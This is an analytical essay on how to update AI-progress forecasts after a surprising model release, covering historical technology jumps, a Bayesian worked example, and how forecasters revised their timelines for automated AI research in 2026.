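AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied 38 trends, including ship size, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The team extended each trend from its earlier records, as a straight line or an exponential, and measured how many years ahead of the trend each new record arrived. They called a jump large if it equaled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

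The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't beat ships across the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were around four times as fast as the fastest liners. AI Impacts (2015) puts the jump at 351 years of progress for carrying a military payload. Gradual improvement produced a sudden record once planes crossed a range threshold, and the exploration threshold in RL might produce one in the same way.

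| Finding across the 38 trends | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 32% |
| Average number of such jumps per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of new data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Share of total progress that came from such jumps | 14% |

These rates are upper limits for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts searched specifically for trends with jumps. Discover magazine reported that the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. So a forecaster who knew nothing else about a technology should give the next record at most about a 1 in 70 chance of being a large jump.

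The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

No AI release could easily qualify as a large jump on this scale. Epoch AI's record of the ECI starts in December 2021, and a model five years ahead of the trend would be astonishing but still far short of 100 years. The study's findings about what follows a jump are more useful. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs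 checking.

Of the 15 trends with a rate change, 14 also had a jump, but a forecaster needs to know what share of jumps came with a rate change. Grace's averages imply about 90 jumps of ten years or more, including the doubtful ones. If each of the 14 trends had just one jump that coincided with a rate change, that share would be about one in six. It could be considerably higher, but most jumps may still have been one-offs, like the Egyptian pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

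### Whether AI should be jumpier than other technologies

Grace (2015) lists four reasons some people expect a massive jump in AI. A single insight may improve software enormously, and a company can use a new algorithm without building a factory. Intelligence may depend on a few simple ingredients, so finding the last one would make a great difference. AI may also eventually improve itself faster than any human team could.

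The argument about factories is weaker for today's flagship models, which need data centres full of chips. Self-improvement is the strongest of the four arguments, but it is at least as good a reason to expect progress to speed up as to expect a single jump.

The main argument for continuity is that companies already work very hard to make AI more capable. When many people compete to improve something, they tend to find and use the large, easy gains early. Big jumps are more likely in things that nobody was trying hard to improve. The AI Impacts data fits this fairly well. The 16 trends that measured a product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. General capability is much closer to the AI industry's purpose than a ship's size was to the purpose of shipping.

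The study included two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of the trend on the ImageNet contest. Two trends are a small sample, but they make it hard to argue that AI is obviously more prone to jumps than other technologies.

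### A worked example with invented probabilities

Suppose a company's models have been improving by 13.6 points a year, and its new model is 5.8 points above the trend. These are Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, but the probabilities and measurement error below are invented for illustration.

The forecaster considers three explanations. Nothing may have changed, in which case the excess is noise. There may have been a level jump of 5.8 points. Or the rate may have doubled about five months before the release, which would also put the model 5.8 points ahead. Six months later, the trend itself will have risen by 6.8 points, so the company's best model should stand at these heights above the trend's level on the day of the release:

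- noise: 6.8 points
- level jump: 5.8 + 6.8 = 12.6 points
- doubled rate: 5.8 + 13.6 = 19.4 points

Before the release, the forecaster gives noise 80%, a level jump 15% and a doubled rate 5%. This makes one real change in four a change of slope, somewhat above the minimum of one in six from the historical data. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Bayes' rule then says to multiply each probability by a weight for how well the explanation predicted the score, and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

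weight = e^(−(observed score − predicted score)² / (2 × 3²))

The score is exactly what we would expect under either of the two real changes, so each has a weight of 1. The expected gap under noise is zero, so noise has a weight of 0.154.

| Explanation | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80% | 38% |
| Level jump | 15% | 46% |
| Doubled rate | 5% | 15% |

The release makes noise a much less likely explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish a jump in level from a doubled rate. A jump in level was three times as likely as a doubled rate before the release, and it still is. A more precise test of the same model would make noise even less likely without changing that ratio.

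The average forecast for six months ahead rises from 8.3 points to 11.4. This 3.1-point increase equals less than three months of progress, although the model itself seemed five months ahead.

Even this overstates the update a little, because the example uses a jump of exactly 5.8 points, a size picked after the score was known. If the forecaster had thought beforehand that a real change could put the model anywhere from 0 to 12 points ahead, the probability that the result was noise would still be about 51%.

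Six months later the company releases another model, which the forecaster measures with the same error.

| Second score | Noise | Level jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 13 | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| 16 | 1% | 74% | 25% |
| 19 | Under 0.1% | 24% | 76% |

A score of 19 raises the probability of a doubled rate from 15% to 76%, and a score of 13 lowers it to 3%. Only a score near 16, halfway between the two predictions, leaves the forecaster unable to tell a jump from a new rate. The second release matters more than the choice of priors. Someone who started with 10% for each kind of change would still put the probability of a doubled rate at only about 8% after a score of 13.

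Distinguishing a jump from a doubled rate mostly requires waiting. The two predictions move apart by about 1.1 points a month, so the gap takes just over five months to reach two standard deviations. Halving the measurement error would reduce that to less than three months.

The example also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and that the forecaster knows which models belong on the trend, and neither assumption is safe with real data. Six months after Mythos, METR's two ratios for Anthropic still supported different explanations, depending on which developers' models METR included. The ratio of 1.9 suggested a lasting speed-up, while the ratio of 1.4 suggested a level jump.

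### Checking an extrapolation from May

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, published in May 2026, shows what happens when someone treats one surprising gain as a new rate. It takes four steps:

1. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months. Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, and the middle of that range is about 3, which suggests a doubling every month.
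2. At the top of the range, horizons double every 0.7 months. The two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos would then contain 2.86 doublings, taking the horizon from 12 hours to 87.
3. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 give 87 × 2⁷ = 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.
4. By the middle of 2027, AI could do tasks that take a person 300 years.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* presents this as a hypothetical and calls it unlikely, though not impossible. Its estimate is also lower than its own assumption implies. Nearly nine months of 2026 remained after the announcement on 7 April, and nearly nine monthly doublings would give about 39,000 hours. At this growth rate, a small difference in dates changes the result by a factor of 3.5.

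If the horizon had doubled every month from 87 hours, it would have reached about 15,000 hours by 20 November. On that day, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of more than 500.

Part of that factor comes from the tasks. Newsroom America notes that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended ones. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the rate METR now reports, they would have reached about 75 hours by November. The new tasks therefore seem to shorten horizons, perhaps by a factor of three. Companies also have better models than the public can use. If these were six months ahead, their horizons would be about three times longer. Both adjustments together raise 27 hours to about 240, still only a sixtieth of 15,000.

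Redwood Research estimates that horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. These longer horizons don't justify the extrapolation, though, because the starting point on those tasks would also have been higher.

The assumed rate caused more of the error than the starting point. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with an upper limit of 55. Starting from 16 hours instead of 87 would lower any later forecast by a factor of about five, while the monthly doublings multiplied the starting point by more than 170. Someone who had accepted the 87 hours as a one-time jump in level and then gone back to doublings every 3.6 months would have expected about 360 hours by 20 November. That is higher than the adjusted 240, but close to it given how rough the adjustments are.

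A horizon of several years would also be hard to interpret. METR explains that its tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually need to collaborate on work that takes months. None involves going back and forth with a human, so METR can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, or how much help from a manager it would need.

### How forecasters revised their estimates

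The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published three updates in 2026 that use three milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same test for all of a company's researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

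| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 April, before Mythos | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| 16 August | Timelines "slightly shorter"; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029 |
| 10 November, after METR's assessment | All the forecasters think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first revision, which had nothing to do with Mythos, to METR's enlarged task set, several new models that stayed on the fast trend, and a re-examination of older data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a single model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

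Mythos hardly moved the timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, four months after that surprising release. The update instead improved the methods by adding forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. This is roughly the reaction the worked example recommends.

METR's assessment in November had a much larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

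| Method | Estimated arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The February estimate moved later when the team also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. With only one point to match, the model gave a lot of weight to very steep growth, and the Mythos extrapolation had the same problem. Adding the second point ruled out some of that growth.

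When a reported result had a very low probability under a model, either the model or the report may be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3, and its 80% figure for AI's share was tentative. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model without reaching a firm conclusion. Their new forecasts make sense if METR's central estimates are about right, but should move a good deal back toward the earlier forecasts if those estimates prove too high.

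Others, including Davidson, reacted less strongly. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating its own research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. The recent speed-up persuaded him that better AI adds a lot of research labour, but he learned much less from it about whether a shortage of compute for experiments will limit what that labour can achieve. He adds that the speed-up matters even if AI didn't cause it, because research effort must then have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion would need.

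Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many others were making corrections they should have made months earlier. Both complaints can be fair. Someone who ignores a series of small signals will have to make one big revision later, which may look like panic over a single report.

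The most detailed case against the November revisions is Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first. He now makes three main objections:

- METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If that had grown to twice its trend level, a model by Greenblatt implies 1.24 times the usual progress without any extra help from AI.
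- Anthropic's staff report speed-ups that are hard to believe. If AI really made each researcher 7 times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up about 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3.
- Automating AI research is not the same as matching experts at everything. METR's assessment covers only the former, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who expects other fields to lack the necessary data.

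The objection about experiments is a good one, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. The OpenAI comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. The survey therefore measures the gain over an older model rather than over no AI, and Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than 1.3.

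Forecasts still differed widely at the end of the month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel (2026) introduces, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Rules for the next surprise

The predictions of 6.8, 12.6 and 19.4 points are useful only if the forecaster writes them down before seeing the second score. In the spring, Todd named several things to watch after Mythos, including whether its 80% time horizon would reach about 6 hours. A comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* later gave METR's figure for the early version as 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is about 1.4 doublings, or five months of progress at METR's current rate, so Mythos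 was ahead on this measure too, but by less than Todd's 6-hour threshold required.

Forecasters who make predictions in advance also have to be consistent. If a high score would raise the forecast, an ordinary score has to lower it, because otherwise the forecaster should have raised it already. Greenblatt lowered his near-term forecasts when there was no jump in 2025. But he also saw a reasonable case that the same year should raise the estimated chance of full automation by 2033, since steady progress makes it safer to extrapolate a fast trend. Tadepalli suspects that most people updated less even-handedly in November.

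**It helps to use several measures with different weaknesses.** A second index built from the first one's data adds very little. Todd also looks at revenue, because companies can game benchmarks more easily than they can fool customers, and at the price of computing power. When he wrote, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and chip rental prices had risen 30% in four months after years of decline. Neither figure measures capability directly, since revenue can rise because a company takes customers from a rival, and rental prices can rise because of a chip shortage. But neither depends on which benchmarks an index includes.

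A broad set of predictions can play the same role. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* on many quantitative measures and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It raised that estimate to about 75% in July, after Mythos. This change is noticeable but far smaller than a slope ratio of 4.28 would suggest.

**A model that is five months ahead of trend brings later milestones forward by five months only if the rate of progress hasn't changed.** A one-time jump in level brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings distant milestones forward by much more than near ones. In the worked example, a milestone 30 points above the trend's level is 26 months away at the old rate. The level jump alone cuts that to 21 months, and the jump combined with a doubled rate cuts it to less than 11.

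**How far a release should change a forecast depends partly on whether the cause of the gain can happen again.** Todd's explanations for Mythos differ greatly on this. A fluke or a catch-up with rivals can't continue. An unusually large training run brings future gains forward, but the company can't keep increasing compute at that rate. AI that speeds up research could keep doing so. Todd also considers whether models are learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that make each further increase in task length easier. A commenter objected that junior developers who can handle weeks-long tasks can't necessarily lead years-long projects.

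When a model is released, the cause of a gain may be unknown outside the company. A forecaster can still assign probabilities to the possible causes and work out what each implies for the next model. For Mythos, most of the causes that seemed plausible in April implied a gain that would last but not grow.

**One release should widen the upper tail of a forecast more than it moves the central estimate.** In the worked example, the average date of the 30-point milestone becomes only about three months earlier, but the chance that it arrives within a year rises from 5% to 15%. METR handled the 2024 speed-up in roughly this way. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report kept a doubling time of seven months as its main estimate but noted that it might have fallen to between three and five months since 2024. Only six data points supported the faster rate at the time, but later data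 confirmed it.

### When waiting costs too much

Preparing for much faster progress can be worthwhile even when a forecaster thinks it unlikely. Suppose that preparing costs $1 million and being unprepared for faster progress costs $10 million. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of faster progress is above 10%. The surprising release in the example raises the chance of a doubled rate from 5% to 15%, which is enough to justify preparing straight away.

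Waiting for the next model is also riskier if progress has sped up. In the example, it takes about five months to distinguish a doubled rate from a level jump. If the rate has doubled, those five months will bring as much progress as ten months did before. A government that needs a year to pass a law, or a company that needs six months to improve its security, would start too late if it waited for a clear answer.

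This reasoning can justify almost any response if the assumed loss is large enough, so it also has to account for false alarms. With the error in the example, chance alone would put about one release in 38 at least 5.8 points above the trend. A result that rare is enough to justify an inexpensive response, such as testing the model more thoroughly or drafting emergency rules. Expensive steps that are hard to reverse should depend more on the second release.

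Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo, despite their very different probabilities, agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. If a decision depends only on whether a probability is above 10%, forecasters who put it at 20% and 50% should make the same choice.
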